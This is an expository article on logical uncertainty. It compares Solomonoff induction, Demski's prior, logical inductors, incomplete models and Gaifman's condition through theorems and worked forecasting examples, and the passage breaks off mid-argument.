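*Using the universal prior for logical uncertainty (retracted)* (cousin_it, 2018), a post on the forum LessWrong, proposed applying Solomonoff's predictor M to logical uncertainty, with theorems as the data. One numbers the sentences of arithmetic and searches for proofs in order of length, updating M on bit N being 1 if the search proves sentence N and 0 if it refutes it. The author expected the probabilities of the remaining sentences to converge far faster than the proof search, reasoning that M picks up every computable regularity, including rules of inference.

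A version of the idea works in the special case where a program can list the sentences and the axioms settle every one of them. A proof search can then compute the whole sequence of answers, which makes it one of the deterministic sources that M learns with finitely many mistakes, provided that M receives the answers in order. But the axioms do not settle every sentence of arithmetic, and the proposal also reveals the bits out of order.

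Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher, replied to the post and asked what result supported the claim about regularities. She knew of a 2011 paper by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, which shows that a version of Solomonoff induction learns to predict a deterministic subsequence, such as even-numbered bits that are always 1. The paper doesn't cover relations between bits, and nobody had proved that M gives two future bits the same probability in advance when they are predictably equal. The author accepted the point and retracted the post.

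The author also gave a small counterexample to the intuition behind it, showing that a claim can have a positive prior probability and agree with all the data without its probability ever approaching 1. The example is a mixture of two hypotheses with equal weights. Under one, the even bits are all 0 and the odd bits are coin tosses. Under the other, the odd bits are all 0 and the even bits are coin tosses. If every observed bit is 0, the claim "all even bits are 0" is true of the data and starts with a probability of 1/2, but its probability drops to 1/3 after each odd bit and returns to 1/2 after each even bit.

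Garrabrant raised a problem with Bayesian mixtures in general. Suppose every even bit is 1 and the odd bits follow no computable pattern. Add a hypothesis that predicts every odd bit correctly. Its weight roughly doubles with each odd bit relative to hypotheses that give 0 and 1 equal probability there. Once it dominates the mixture, it predicts a 0 on some even bit with 90% confidence. The bit is 1, so its weight falls by a factor of ten, but it more than regains that weight over the next four odd bits. This can repeat forever, so the mixture never settles on the rule about even bits. In logical induction, adding such a hypothesis does no harm, because a trader that bets only on the even bits earns money from each bad forecast without having to predict the odd ones.

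The post's author objected that this complaint was against Bayes' theorem, not just against Solomonoff. Garrabrant agreed, but limited the complaint to priors that give the real world probability 0. M is such a prior for arithmetic. The vote in the previous argument relied only on theorems having a 1 and refutable sentences a 0, so M gives probability 0 to the set of strings that get every theorem and every refutable sentence right. The proposal therefore has the same weakness as conditioning M on more axioms each day, because the probabilities it divides by approach 0.

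Wei Dai, another participant, had a more practical objection. One short program searches all proofs of up to, say, 10^100 characters, prints the correct bit for every sentence it settles, and tosses a coin for the rest. It fits every bit that a feasible proof search could reveal, and few programs of similar length do as well. M would therefore put most of its weight on such programs, which are useless for estimating whether a sentence is true before the proof search reaches it. The author replied that a prior favoring fast programs might help. Charlie Steiner pointed out that a prior based only on speed would favor a lookup table of known results, so the prior has to balance speed against length.

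### A prior over theories

Abram Demski had considered updating M on sentences six years earlier, in *Logical Prior Probability* (2012), and proposed a different prior because of two defects in M. First, nothing in M connects the bits to logic, so after an update on some accepted sentences it still gives positive probability to their negations. Second, the programs that make up M print their bits in order, whereas the consequences of a theory emerge in whatever order someone finds the proofs, and no general method can sort them.

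Demski first looked at programs that print pairs of a location and a bit, such as "bit 40 is 1", in any order. He considered three rules for a program that later prints "bit 40 is 0": keep the earlier bit, discard the program, or keep the latest bit. Each rule gives a prior that dominates the one before it. But the last rule allows endless revision, which makes its prior impossible to approximate.

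His own proposal builds a random theory instead. It draws sentences at random, with shorter ones more likely, discards any sentence that contradicts those already kept, and continues forever. The probability of a sentence is the chance that it ends up in the theory. Theorems have probability 1, because they never contradict the kept sentences and the process eventually draws each one. Refutable sentences have probability 0, and the other laws of probability hold. Garrabrant and colleagues credit the paper with the first formal statement they know of that a reasoner should give positive probability to every consistent theory a program can list.

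No program can carry out the discarding step exactly, because a contradiction may take arbitrarily long to find. Demski's approximation samples many theories, spends t steps looking for contradictions in each, and lets t grow. The fraction of samples that contain φ converges to the probability of φ. In a 2009 online discussion, *prior over assertions*, Demski worried that such a prior must sometimes take probability away, when a theory that has already contributed turns out to be inconsistent, whereas approximating M only ever adds it. The limit still exists because each theory's contribution is added at most once and removed at most once.

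This prior handles deduction well but generalizes badly. Suppose the reasoner learns that a property Q holds for exactly 90% of the numbers below 10^100, and asks about one of them that has a short description. The probability that Q holds for it should be about 90%, but the prior gives about 50%. This is because "Q holds of this number" and "Q does not hold of this number" are both short, so the process is about equally likely to draw either one first, and a sentence drawn that early rarely conflicts with the 90% total. A logical inductor's prices would follow the 90% frequency, as long as no efficient method could pick out the exceptions.

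A later modification, described in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, samples programs that list sentences instead of sampling the sentences themselves. *a problem with the modified demski prior* argues that this change does not restore Solomonoff's performance on empirical data, but the argument is a proof sketch with an acknowledged gap at the end. Logical inductors do have a theorem on this point, which is that P_∞ dominates M.

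### What a computer can approximate

None of these ideals is computable, but they are uncomputable to different degrees. A program can approximate M from below, with estimates that only rise toward the true value. A function is limit computable if a program can produce estimates that converge to its true value, even if they rise and fall along the way. Leike and Hutter compare a limit-computable function to an anytime algorithm, which gives a provisional answer of unknown accuracy whenever it is stopped. They argue that any ideal model of learning should be at least limit computable, since otherwise no ordinary computer can approach it.

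A universal predictor whose probabilities add up properly can at best be limit computable. If a program could compute such a predictor, another program could use it to generate a sequence in which each bit is one to which the predictor assigns no more than half the probability, given the bits before it. The predictor would give the first t bits of this sequence a probability of at most 2^−t, so it would not dominate the computable distribution that produces the sequence with certainty.

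P_∞ is neither computable nor approximable from below. It is not computable because it dominates M. It is also a true probability distribution, so if one could approximate it from below, it would be computable. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) proves this in a related setting for distributions whose probabilities sum to exactly 1. The reason carries over to strings of any fixed length. Once the lower estimates total 0.99, each of them is within 0.01 of the true probability.

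This argument does not apply to M, because M(x0) and M(x1) sum to less than M(x). There are two ways to repair this. Solomonoff's normalization, M_norm, keeps the ratio of M(x1) to M(x0) and rescales both so that they sum to M_norm(x). The measure mixture removes the contribution of every program that prints only finitely many bits, then multiplies by a constant to normalize the result. Leike and Hutter worked out how hard each version is to compute.

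| Predictor | Probabilities add up | Probability of a string | Forecast of the next bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | no | approximable from below | limit computable |
| M_norm | yes | limit computable | limit computable |
| Measure mixture | only after rescaling | not limit computable | not limit computable |
| P_∞ | yes | limit computable | limit computable |
| Day-n prices | approximately | computable | computable |

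The measure mixture is harder to compute because determining whether a program prints forever requires answering infinitely many halting questions, one for each further bit. Leike and Hutter prove this negative result for a specially constructed universal computer, not for every universal computer. Their list does not include versions of M with reflective oracles, which answer questions about programs that can consult the same oracle.

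M's one computational advantage over P_∞ is that its probabilities can be approximated from below, and it loses this advantage in forecasting. The next-bit forecast is a ratio M(x1)/M(x), and a better estimate of the denominator lowers the ratio. Leike and Hutter prove that these forecasts cannot be approximated from below, so M and P_∞ are equally hard to compute as forecasters. Running a logical inductor is an anytime algorithm for P_∞, with the daily prices as provisional answers. No program can bound how far those prices still have to move, because such a bound would make P_∞ computable.

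The comparison with M therefore holds only for a reasoner that thinks for an unlimited time after receiving each bit, before forecasting the next. The error bound does not count this thinking time. On every actual day, domination can fail completely. In the algorithm from the 2016 paper, only finitely many sentences have a nonzero price on day n, so all sufficiently long strings have a price of zero, although M gives each of them a positive probability. Each string eventually gets its fair price, but longer strings may have to wait longer, and a sensor that delivers a reading every day keeps lengthening the string. Forecasts made on a deadline need guarantees that hold for the day-n prices.

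## Forecasting the next observation in real time

A reasoner with a sensor has to forecast bit n before the sensor delivers it. Its forecast is P_n(b_n), the price on day n of the sentence "the nth bit is 1", and it can use only a finite amount of computation to set that price.

Suppose that each reading enters the deductive process as an axiom the day after its forecast, and that traders can see earlier readings when they write their orders. The algorithm from the 2016 paper still works, because it sets each day's prices from that day's orders and the sentences established so far, whatever their source. Adding the readings as axioms also avoids the tiny denominators that make conditional prices hard to control.

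### A bet against any lasting bias

One kind of trader can show how the price behaves on very different streams. It uses a weighting, an efficient rule that gives each day n a number w_n between 0 and 1. The rule may use the earlier bits and the prices up to day n, but it must vary continuously with the prices. For example, a weighting could be 1 on even days and 0 on odd days, or it could be 1 when the price of b_n is below 50 cents and fall smoothly to 0 as the price rises from 50 to 60 cents.

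For every weighting whose total grows without limit, the weighted average of "bit minus price" tends to zero:

Σ w_i (b_i − P_i(b_i)) / Σ w_i → 0,

where b_i counts as 1 or 0 according to the reading. Garrabrant and colleagues call this property Unbiasedness From Feedback (Theorem 4.3.8). They prove it for sentences whose truth an efficient program can work out before the next forecast in the series is due. A sensor supplies the answers directly, and a short argument covers that case.

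The trader starts with $1 and picks a small fraction λ, such as 0.1. Each day it buys λ · w_n shares of b_n for every dollar it then has. The next reading multiplies its wealth by 1 + λ w_n (b_n − P_n(b_n)). This factor is always positive, so the trader can never lose more than its $1. Under the logical induction criterion its wealth must therefore stay below some number C. Since ln(1 + x) is at least x − x² for small x, taking logarithms gives

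weighted average of (bit − price) ≤ λ + ln C / (λ Σ w_i).

The last term goes to zero as the total weight grows, so the long-run average is at most λ. Since λ can be arbitrarily small, prices cannot stay too low on average. The same argument with a trader that sells shares shows that prices cannot stay too high either.

Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time and the price of heads stays at 60 cents. With λ = 0.1 and a weight of 1 every day, each head multiplies the trader's wealth by 1.04 and each tail by 0.94. After 1,000 flips with 700 heads, $1 has grown to about $7,300.

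### Four streams

Suppose each bit is an independent coin flip that comes up 1 with probability 70%, and suppose the price of b_n fell below 68 cents on infinitely many days. Take a weighting that is 1 below 68 cents and falls to 0 at 69 cents. About 70% of the bits on the weighted days are 1, because no rule that uses only the past can pick out flips that favor 0. The price on those days is at most 69 cents, so a bias of at least 1 cent would persist forever, which the result above rules out. The same argument works for any other threshold, so with probability 1 the price tends to 70 cents.

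Solomonoff's forecast also tends to 70%, and its expected squared errors have a bounded sum. A finite Bayesian mixture does well if it contains the right coin. For example, if a mixture gives equal starting weights to a 50% coin and a 70% coin, then after 100 flips with 70 heads, the odds favor the 70% coin by about 3,700 to 1. But if the true coin lands heads 60% of the time, the daily price would go to 60 cents, while the mixture's forecast would go to 50%, because the 50% coin fits the data slightly better than the 70% coin.

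For an example of a stream that is quick to compute, let bit n be 1 exactly when n is prime. A program can check this by trying every smaller divisor, which takes time polynomial in n, so a weighting can single out the prime days. If the price of bit n on day n were below 99 cents on infinitely many prime days, the bias would never vanish. The price therefore tends to $1 on prime days and to zero on the others. Garrabrant and colleagues also show that a logical inductor's prices on day n tend to the truth even for bits as far ahead as bit n².

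If a program of k bits computes the stream, the probabilities that Solomonoff's predictor gives to the wrong bit at each step sum to at most k ln 2 plus a constant. *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (Bauwens and Kuznetsov, 2026) restates this classic result. A finite mixture learns the stream if one of its hypotheses computes it.

**A stream that is slow to compute.** Let bit n be 1 exactly when digit number 2^n of π is odd. On day 60, that digit is more than 10^18 places out. Known methods need roughly 2^n steps to compute it, and traders have only polynomial time. If no efficient method can guess these digits better than chance, half the bits are 1 on the days selected by any weighting, and the price tends to 50 cents.

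The reasoner can nevertheless discover what the sensor is reporting. The sentence "b_n is true exactly when digit 2^n of π is odd" is short and easy to write down, and the readings and the axioms of arithmetic together imply it for every n. Logical inductors learn efficiently computable sequences of theorems, so its price on day n tends to $1. The reasoner becomes nearly certain of the rule behind the sensor but still prices each new bit at 50 cents, because it remains uncertain whether the digit is odd, which is a purely logical question.

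Solomonoff's predictor has no logical uncertainty, so a short program for the digits of π lets it learn the stream with a bounded total error. A finite mixture that contains this program also learns the stream, but it has to calculate each digit before forecasting it, which takes exponential time. A market could do the same if its traders had more time. Garrabrant and colleagues note that their framework doesn't depend on defining efficiency as polynomial time, and that a looser definition gives a smarter but slower market. Traders allowed about 2^n steps would learn this stream, but some other stream would still take too long for them to compute.

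Suppose each odd bit is a coin flip and each even bit follows a rule, repeating the odd bit before it, as in 11 00 00 11 00. On even days a trader can buy b_n if the last reading was 1 and sell it if the last reading was 0, so the even-day price must tend to the correct bit. On odd days the coin argument applies, and the price tends to the coin's frequency of 1s.

| Stream | Day-n price of b_n | Solomonoff's forecast (normalized) | Finite Bayesian mixture |
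|---|---|---|---|
| 70% coin | tends to 0.7 | tends to 0.7 | tends to 0.7 if it contains that coin |
| 1 on prime days | tends to the correct bit | tends to the correct bit | tends to the correct bit if a hypothesis computes it |
| Parity of digit 2^n of π | tends to 0.5 if the digits are hard to guess | tends to the correct bit | correct if a hypothesis computes it, but too slow |
| Noise, then its repeat | correct on even days | correct on even days | can lose the rule |

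### Hypotheses that predict everything

A Bayesian mixture can stop predicting by the rule because each of its hypotheses has to give a probability to every bit, and a hypothesis's weight depends on all of those probabilities.

Suppose the odd bits are 1 with probability 95%, and the mixture has two hypotheses. Under the "repeat" hypothesis, odd bits are fair coin flips and each even bit repeats the one before. Under the "mostly ones" hypothesis, every bit is 1 with probability 95%, independently. The pairs 11 and 00 each have probability 0.5 under "repeat", but about 0.90 and 0.0025 respectively under "mostly ones".

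After 100 pairs, of which 95 are 11 and five are 00, the odds favor "mostly ones" by about 7 trillion to 1. When an odd bit is 0, the mixture still forecasts a 1 for the next bit with 95% confidence, and it is wrong every time. "Repeat" forecast every even bit correctly, but it lost its weight because it forecast the odd bits poorly.

A trader that bets only on even days doesn't have this problem, because its profit doesn't depend on the odd bits. It would still push the prices of the even bits toward the rule if the odd bits followed no computable probability distribution.

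We could fix this example by adding a third hypothesis to the mixture that uses a 95% coin for the odd bits and the repeat rule for the even ones. In general, though, this fix requires modeling the noise correctly to learn the rule. Solomonoff's mixture contains every computable model of the noise, so it handles odd bits drawn from any computable distribution. If their distribution isn't computable, no hypothesis in the mixture is true of the whole stream, and the standard error bound doesn't apply.

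### Learning part of a stream with Solomonoff's predictor

*Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) showed that Solomonoff's predictor can learn some things reliably even if none of its hypotheses describes the whole world. The paper's motivating example was a stream of images of characters, each followed by the code for that character. The rule from image to code may be simple even if no computable distribution describes which images turn up.

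A partial rule is a computable function f that maps every finite string of bits to 0, 1 or "no prediction" for the next bit. If f makes infinitely many predictions on some stream and all of them are right, then M_norm, the normalized version of Solomonoff's predictor, gives the correct bit a probability that tends to 1 on the positions where f predicts (Theorem 10). The other bits can be arbitrary.

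The proof compares M with a smaller quantity m(x), the probability that a program fed coin tosses prints exactly x and then halts. Let x be the data so far, at a point where f predicts the next bit. Let c be the correct next bit and d the wrong one.

1. A machine can watch the output of any program and stop it at its first violation of f. Programs whose output begins with xd then behave like programs that print xd and halt, so M(xd) is at most a constant times m(xd).
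2. Changing the last bit of a string takes only a few extra lines of code, so m(xd) and m(xc) agree up to a constant factor.
3. Along any infinite stream, m becomes negligible compared with M, so m(xc)/M(xc) tends to zero.

Together these give that M(xd)/M(xc) tends to zero, which is the theorem.

Unnormalized M can fail on the stream of repeated bits. Lattimore and colleagues prove that for some choice of odd bits, the probability M gives to the correct even bit does not converge to 1 (Theorem 12). The failure comes from programs that print the data so far and then nothing more. Lattimore and colleagues construct strings after which these programs account for nearly all of M's probability, then double each bit to produce the same problem in a stream of repeated bits. At such points M gives a large probability to the stream ending. Normalization removes that possibility, which does no harm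 when the reasoner's sensor keeps running.

The third step relied on an unpublished result that Lattimore and colleagues cited as a private communication. Bauwens and Kuznetsov found no public proof of it and obtained the limit by a different method, which also gives a rate. Let e_n be the probability that M_norm gives to the wrong bit at a position where the rule applies. If a program of k bits decides whether a string obeys the rule, the sum of e_n² over all such positions is at most a constant times k⁴ · 2^(2k). Because this sum is finite, e_n tends to zero.

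The exponential growth in k makes this bound far weaker than the ordinary one for a fully computable stream. Bauwens and Kuznetsov don't know whether a polynomial bound holds for rules in general, but they prove one for classification, where the stream alternates between inputs and labels, and each label is determined by a program that runs within a fixed computable time limit. The squared errors on the labels then add up to at most a constant times k³(log k)⁴, however complicated the inputs are.

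The plain errors e_n can have an infinite sum even when the sum of their squares is finite. For example, the squares of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on add up to about 1.64, but the numbers themselves add up to more than any fixed number. Lattimore and colleagues had suggested that the sum of the plain errors might be proportional to the complexity of the rule. Bauwens and Kuznetsov disproved this by finding a computable rule and arbitrarily long strings on which the sum grows at least like log N/(log log N)², where N is the length of the string.

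Lattimore and colleagues also asked about probabilistic rules, such as "every even bit is 1 with probability 80%". *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) extends the theorem to such rules for a version of Solomonoff's predictor that uses a reflective oracle.

This ability doesn't automatically pass to a predictor that dominates M. For example, an equal mixture of M_norm and one other hypothesis dominates M. If that hypothesis gets all the odd bits right but every so often makes a confident mistake on an even bit, the mixture can go on making those mistakes forever, for the reason Garrabrant gave in his objection to Bayesian mixtures. So P_∞ dominating M does not by itself prove that P_∞ learns partial rules. The argument for the daily prices uses traders, not domination.

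### Incomplete models

*Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) turns the idea of a partial rule into a general theory of forecasting. An ordinary hypothesis is a single probability distribution over infinite streams. An incomplete model is a convex set of such distributions, meaning that any weighted average of two members is also a member. The repeated-bit rule corresponds to the set of all distributions under which every even bit equals the one before it, and this set does not constrain the odd bits.

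Incomplete models can also constrain the observations without determining any of them. Suppose each observation is 0, 1 or 2. An incomplete model might be the set of distributions that always give each value probability at least 0.1. As Kosoy points out, this set describes any process seen through a noisy sensor that replaces the true state with a uniformly random value 30% of the time.

In this theory, a forecaster takes the observations so far and returns a probability distribution over complete streams that begin with them. For each incomplete model 𝓜 and history y, let 𝓜(y) be the set of forecasts the model allows after y. When there are finitely many possible histories of each length, 𝓜(y) is the set of distributions obtained by conditioning members of 𝓜 on y, together with the limits of such distributions.

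Kosoy's main theorem is that, for any countable collection of incomplete models, there is a single forecaster that converges to every true model in the collection. That is, if the true distribution belongs to a model 𝓜 in the collection, then with probability 1 the distance between the forecast and 𝓜(y) tends to zero as the history y grows. Several models in the collection may be true at once.

The distance is the Kantorovich–Rubinstein metric, the largest difference between two distributions' averages of any quantity that varies smoothly from stream to stream. Kosoy rescales it every day, since two distributions that agree on a long past would otherwise count as close however much their forecasts for the next day differed. The rescaling determines how far ahead the forecast has to be reliable. For repeated bits, one choice of scale ensures that, for each fixed k, the forecast probability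 that the pair k places ahead will match tends to 1. A Bayesian whose hypotheses include the true distribution gets a stronger guarantee, that forecasts over an arbitrarily long future become reliable.

In exchange, the true distribution can be much more complicated than the forecaster. Within the limits of the model, an adversary may even choose the observations in response to the forecasts. Kosoy points out that the ordinary Bayesian setting is often unrealistic because it requires the environment to be simpler than the observer.

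The proof uses a market like the one in logical induction. Gamblers bet against the forecaster, which picks a forecast at which their combined bets make no net profit. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a forecast exists. In the example with values 0, 1 and 2, suppose the forecast gives 0 a probability of 5%. A gambler can then buy a share in "the next value is 0" for 5 cents, and that share is worth at least 10 cents on average under every distribution in the model. In general, whenever a forecast lies outside a closed convex set, some bet has a positive expected profit under every member of the set, which is why the theory requires convexity. Because the gamblers' profits stay bounded, the forecast cannot stay far outside a true model.

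Kosoy notes that, for repeated bits and one-step forecasts, the theorem is a case of "sleeping experts", a machine learning setting where advisers may abstain. The general theorem covers advisers that forecast only one property of an observation, such as whether it is an odd number. But Kosoy does not consider computation, so the theorem guarantees that a forecaster exists without bounding how long it takes to run. It does not help forecast the digits of π, where the rule is known and the difficulty is working out what it implies.

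### Putnam's diagonal stream

*At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) recounts that the philosopher Hilary Putnam wanted a theory of inductive reasoning whose language could express scientific hypotheses and whose probabilities were accessible, ideally to a computing machine. Putnam also found an obstacle to any computable method of prediction.

The obstacle is a stream like the one that rules out a computable universal predictor. Each bit is 1 if the predictor, run on the earlier bits, gives a 1 a probability below one half, and 0 otherwise. After 1,000 bits the predictor's logarithmic loss is at least 693, while a forecaster that used the rule would have zero loss.

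A finite Bayesian mixture can do especially badly on its own diagonal stream. For example, a mixture might start with equal weights on a coin that lands 1 with probability 90% and one that lands 1 with probability 10%. The forecast is 50%, so the first bit is 0. That bit shifts the weights to 0.1 and 0.9, and the forecast falls to 18%, so the second bit is 1. The weights are now equal again, so the cycle repeats forever, with a 0 after every forecast of 50% and a 1 after every forecast of 18%.

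Solomonoff's predictor learns the diagonal stream of any computable predictor, because that stream is computable. M_norm always assigns the actual bit a probability of at most 50% on its own diagonal stream. The error bound doesn't apply to that stream, because no program can compute it.

Logical induction is computable, so it cannot escape in this way. Let b_n be true exactly when the market's price for b_n on day n is below 50 cents. The obvious trader would buy b_n below 50 cents and sell it at every other price, but the continuity rule excludes this trader.

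Continuous traders still push the price toward 50 cents. Suppose a trader buys on day n with weight w_n equal to 2^n times the price's shortfall below 50 cents, capped at 1. It buys only when the price is below 50 cents, and on those days the bit is 1, so the bias is always more than 50 cents. A lasting bias is impossible, so the weights have a finite sum and tend to zero. A trader that sells above 50 cents gives the matching bound for higher prices. From some day on, the price on day n therefore stays within 2^−n dollars of 50 cents. If day 100 is late enough, the gap that day is less than 10^−30 dollars.

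The bit depends on which side of 50 cents the price falls, which now depends on differences too small for the trader's orders to respond to. Garrabrant and colleagues describe the continuity rule as giving traders only finite-precision access to prices. A trader also can't work out the bit in advance, since that would take as long as computing the market's prices.

The forecasts are calibrated in a limited sense. With a weight of 1 every day, the average gap between bit and price must tend to zero, so half of the bits are 1 in the long run. Rounding every forecast to the nearest percent eventually puts them all in the 50% group, and half of those events happen. But if prices strictly below 50 cents are separated from the rest, the events happen every time in one group and never in the other. Logical induction's guarantee covers weightings that vary continuously with the price, and the weighting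 for this split jumps at 50 cents.

### The missing bound

The length of a program for the data gives a bound, known in advance up to a constant, on the total error of Solomonoff's predictor, but the daily prices have no such bound.

For a rule that an efficient program can apply without error, the criterion implies that the market's total error on a given stream is finite. Suppose that each time the rule applies, a trader buys one share of the predicted outcome for every dollar it has. If the market gives that outcome a probability of 1 − e, the trader's wealth grows by a factor of 1 + e. The criterion requires this wealth to stay bounded, so the errors e must have a finite sum. But it does not limit how large the bound can be, so it does not limit how large the sum can be either.

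The criterion alone gives no numerical bound on the error of any particular day's forecast, because changes on finitely many days don't affect whether it is satisfied. If we replaced every forecast in the first billion days with a confident wrong one, every theorem about the limits would still hold. Garrabrant and colleagues define prices as becoming accurate "in a timely manner" if, for every margin of error, there is a day after which the forecasts stay within it, and they note that this day may come very late.

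Two logical inductors observing the stream of prime days could both satisfy the logical induction criterion even if one forecasts well from the second week and the other only after a billion days. A useful convergence bound therefore has to come from a particular algorithm, and Garrabrant and colleagues describe the bounds for theirs as poor.

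## General laws that observation never settles

Suppose a lamp flashes once a day and every flash is green. A logical inductor that records the colors will predict that the next flash is green with a probability that tends to 1. But a law of nature covers every case, and no number of observations will make the reasoner certain that all the flashes are green.

Let B(n) be the sentence "the nth flash is green", where B is a predicate that the axioms of arithmetic do not mention. Each day the reasoner adds the next instance, B(1), then B(2) and so on, to the deductive process. The law is the sentence "for all n, B(n)".

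The axioms and observations together cannot prove the law. A proof has finitely many lines, so it can use only finitely many observations. If the last one it uses is B(5,000), a red flash 5,001 would make the law false while leaving everything the proof relies on true. The axioms and observations cannot refute the law either, because they are all true if every flash is green. Non-dogmatism therefore keeps the law's limiting price strictly between $0 and $1.

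A trader who thinks the law is underpriced can buy a share of it, but the share will never be worth $1 in every plausible world. Garrabrant and colleagues treat a sentence that begins with "for all" as an elementary sentence, and under the axioms of logic the law implies each instance B(n), but the instances don't imply the law. A world where the law is true and some B(n) is false therefore eventually stops being plausible, while a world where every B(n) is true and the law is false remains plausible forever.

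### The law and the list of its instances

The law differs from the claim that flash 1 is green, flash 2 is green, and so on through all the ordinary numbers. No finite sentence about B states that whole list, but the list has a probability, which is the limit of the probability that the first n flashes are green as n grows. Let q be the list's probability under the reasoner's limiting forecasts before it sees any flashes. Uniform non-dogmatism makes q greater than 0. After n green flashes, the probability that all the others are green too is q divided by the original probability that the first n are green, and this ratio tends to 1 as n grows.

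Let r be the law's limiting price before any flashes. The law implies every instance, so r is at most q. It is strictly less than q because the sentences "the first n flashes are green, but the law is false" are consistent with one another and with the axioms, so uniform non-dogmatism keeps their limiting prices above some fixed ε > 0. Those prices tend to q − r as n grows, so q − r is at least ε.

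For example, suppose the list of instances starts with a probability q of 20%, the law starts with a probability r of 15%, and the probability of ten green flashes in a row is 25%. After ten green flashes, the list has a probability of 80% and the law has a probability of 60%. If the probability of a hundred green flashes in a row is 20.2%, then after a hundred flashes the list is at 99% and the law is at 74%. As the green flashes continue, the list's probability approaches 100% and the law's approaches 75%.

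### Numbers that nobody can count to

The remaining 25% goes to worlds where flashes 1, 2, 3 and so on are all green but some other flash is not. We could never reach that flash's number by counting. Logicians call such numbers non-standard, and the axioms of Peano arithmetic cannot rule them out.

To see why, suppose we add a new name c to the language, along with the assumptions "c is greater than 1", "c is greater than 2" and so on, and the assumption "flash c is not green". Any contradiction would follow from finitely many of these assumptions and finitely many observations. These are all true if c is an ordinary number larger than every number they mention, so there is no contradiction. A set of sentences without a contradiction has a model, and in that model c comes after every ordinary number.

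Nobody will ever see flash c, because it doesn't happen on day 1, day 2 or any other day with an ordinary number. A person who says "all the flashes are green" does not mean to include it. But the reasoner's language has no sentence that restricts "all n" to the ordinary numbers.

### Gaifman's condition

The logician Haim Gaifman proposed in 1964 that the probability of a general statement should equal the limit of the probabilities of its instances taken together:

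P(for all n, ψ(n)) = lim P(ψ(1) and ψ(2) and … and ψ(n)).

This is Gaifman's condition. It makes r equal q in the lamp example, so green flashes raise the law's probability toward 1. For example, a reasoner that satisfies the condition and starts with equal weights on "every flash is green" and "the colors are fair coin tosses" gives the law a probability of about 99.9% after ten green flashes.

The condition doesn't help a reasoner that starts by giving the law probability 0. A reasoner certain that the flashes are independent coin tosses gives n green flashes in a row probability 2^−n, so it gives the law probability 0, and no observation can change that. Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, therefore combine Gaifman's condition with a principle they name after Antoine Augustin Cournot, which requires a positive probability for anything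 possible. They prove that the two together allow learning in the limit, and they construct a probability that satisfies both.

However, this works only with a weakened form of Cournot's principle. The strong form gives positive probability to every sentence that is true in some model, and Hutter and colleagues show that this conflicts with Gaifman's condition. In arithmetic, Gaifman's condition also conflicts with non-dogmatism. An example is the statement "no number encodes a proof of 1=0 from the Peano axioms". Peano arithmetic can prove this of each particular number by checking that number, so Gaifman's condition gives the general statement probability 1. But Gödel proved that Peano arithmetic, if consistent, cannot prove the general statement, so non-dogmatism keeps the statement's limiting price below $1.

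### When arithmetic is certain and only the observations are not

Gaifman and Snir (1982), in *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness*, developed the earlier theory closest to this problem. Their language has an arithmetical part, with names for the whole numbers and symbols for addition and multiplication, and an empirical part, with finitely many predicates such as "toss n lands heads". All their worlds contain exactly the ordinary numbers, and the same arithmetical facts hold in all of them. The worlds differ only in empirical facts, such as whether toss 13 lands heads.

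A reasoner of this kind has no logical uncertainty about arithmetic, because it assigns every arithmetical truth probability 1 from the start. The definition of a probability includes Gaifman's condition. The language can also express complicated hypotheses about the data, for instance that a stream is computable or is a typical run of coin tosses.

Their main result about evidence assumes a list of test sentences that separates the worlds, meaning that any two worlds disagree about at least one sentence on the list. With probability 1, as the reasoner learns which of these sentences are true, its probability for each hypothesis in the language tends to 1 if the hypothesis is true and to 0 if it is false. Two reasoners who start with different probabilities also come to agree, on all hypotheses at once, if they give probability 0 to the same events.

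If B is the only empirical predicate, the colors of the flashes separate Gaifman and Snir's worlds, because those worlds can differ only in the colors. The convergence theorem doesn't carry over to a logical inductor because the colors don't separate its worlds. Two of them can match on every flash and still differ on whether the law is true.

The theorem also gives only limited assurance. Gaifman and Snir call it an "inner justification" because "with probability 1" refers to the reasoner's own starting probabilities, and they note that without further assumptions there is no estimate of how long convergence takes. They also prove that for a reasoner to give positive probability to more kinds of consistent hypotheses, its probabilities must be harder to define. In Putnam's simple example, a computable predictor gives probability 0 to the diagonal stream built to defeat it.

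### What a computer cannot do

Gaifman's condition is much more demanding once arithmetic itself is uncertain. Mercier and colleagues prove that if a probability assigns 1 to every theorem of Peano arithmetic and satisfies Gaifman's condition, it assigns 1 to every true sentence of arithmetic and 0 to every false one.

The argument proceeds one quantifier at a time. For a statement such as "every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes", arithmetic can check each instance. If all the instances are true, each has probability 1, so the general statement does too. If one is false, the general statement has probability 0. Putting another quantifier in front gives a statement whose instances are of this kind. Those instances already have probability 0 or 1, so the same reasoning settles the new statement. Repeating this step settles statements with any number of quantifiers.

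Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic picks out exactly the true sentences. Every limit-computable function has a formula of arithmetic that defines it, so no probability that satisfies Gaifman's condition is even limit computable.

Gaifman and Snir knew of the problem. They called a probability definable if a formula defines its values on sentences without quantifiers, because those values fix all the others. Mercier and colleagues object that such a definition covers only sentences that use no arithmetic beyond the names of numbers, which defeats the purpose of having a rich language. They also show that dropping Gaifman's condition from the definition would not be enough, because the condition follows from the assumption that every world contains exactly the ordinary numbers.

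A less ambitious reasoner might apply Gaifman's condition only to laws whose instances a program can check, which logicians call Π₁ statements. Will Sawin and Abram Demski found in 2013 that even this has a drawback, in a report that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute released with its *New report* (2014). If the reasoner's probabilities are computable in the limit, obey some plausible laws of coherence, and tend to 1 on true Π₁ statements, then they become arbitrarily low on some short true Π₂ statements. Π₂ statements have the form "for every m there is an n such that…", and "this program prints infinitely many marks" is an example.

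We can see how this happens by building a program Q that reads the reasoner's prices. Let φ be the sentence "Q prints infinitely many marks". Starting with n = 1, Q searches from day n onward for a day when the price of φ is at most 1/n dollars. When it finds one, it prints a mark and moves on to n + 1.

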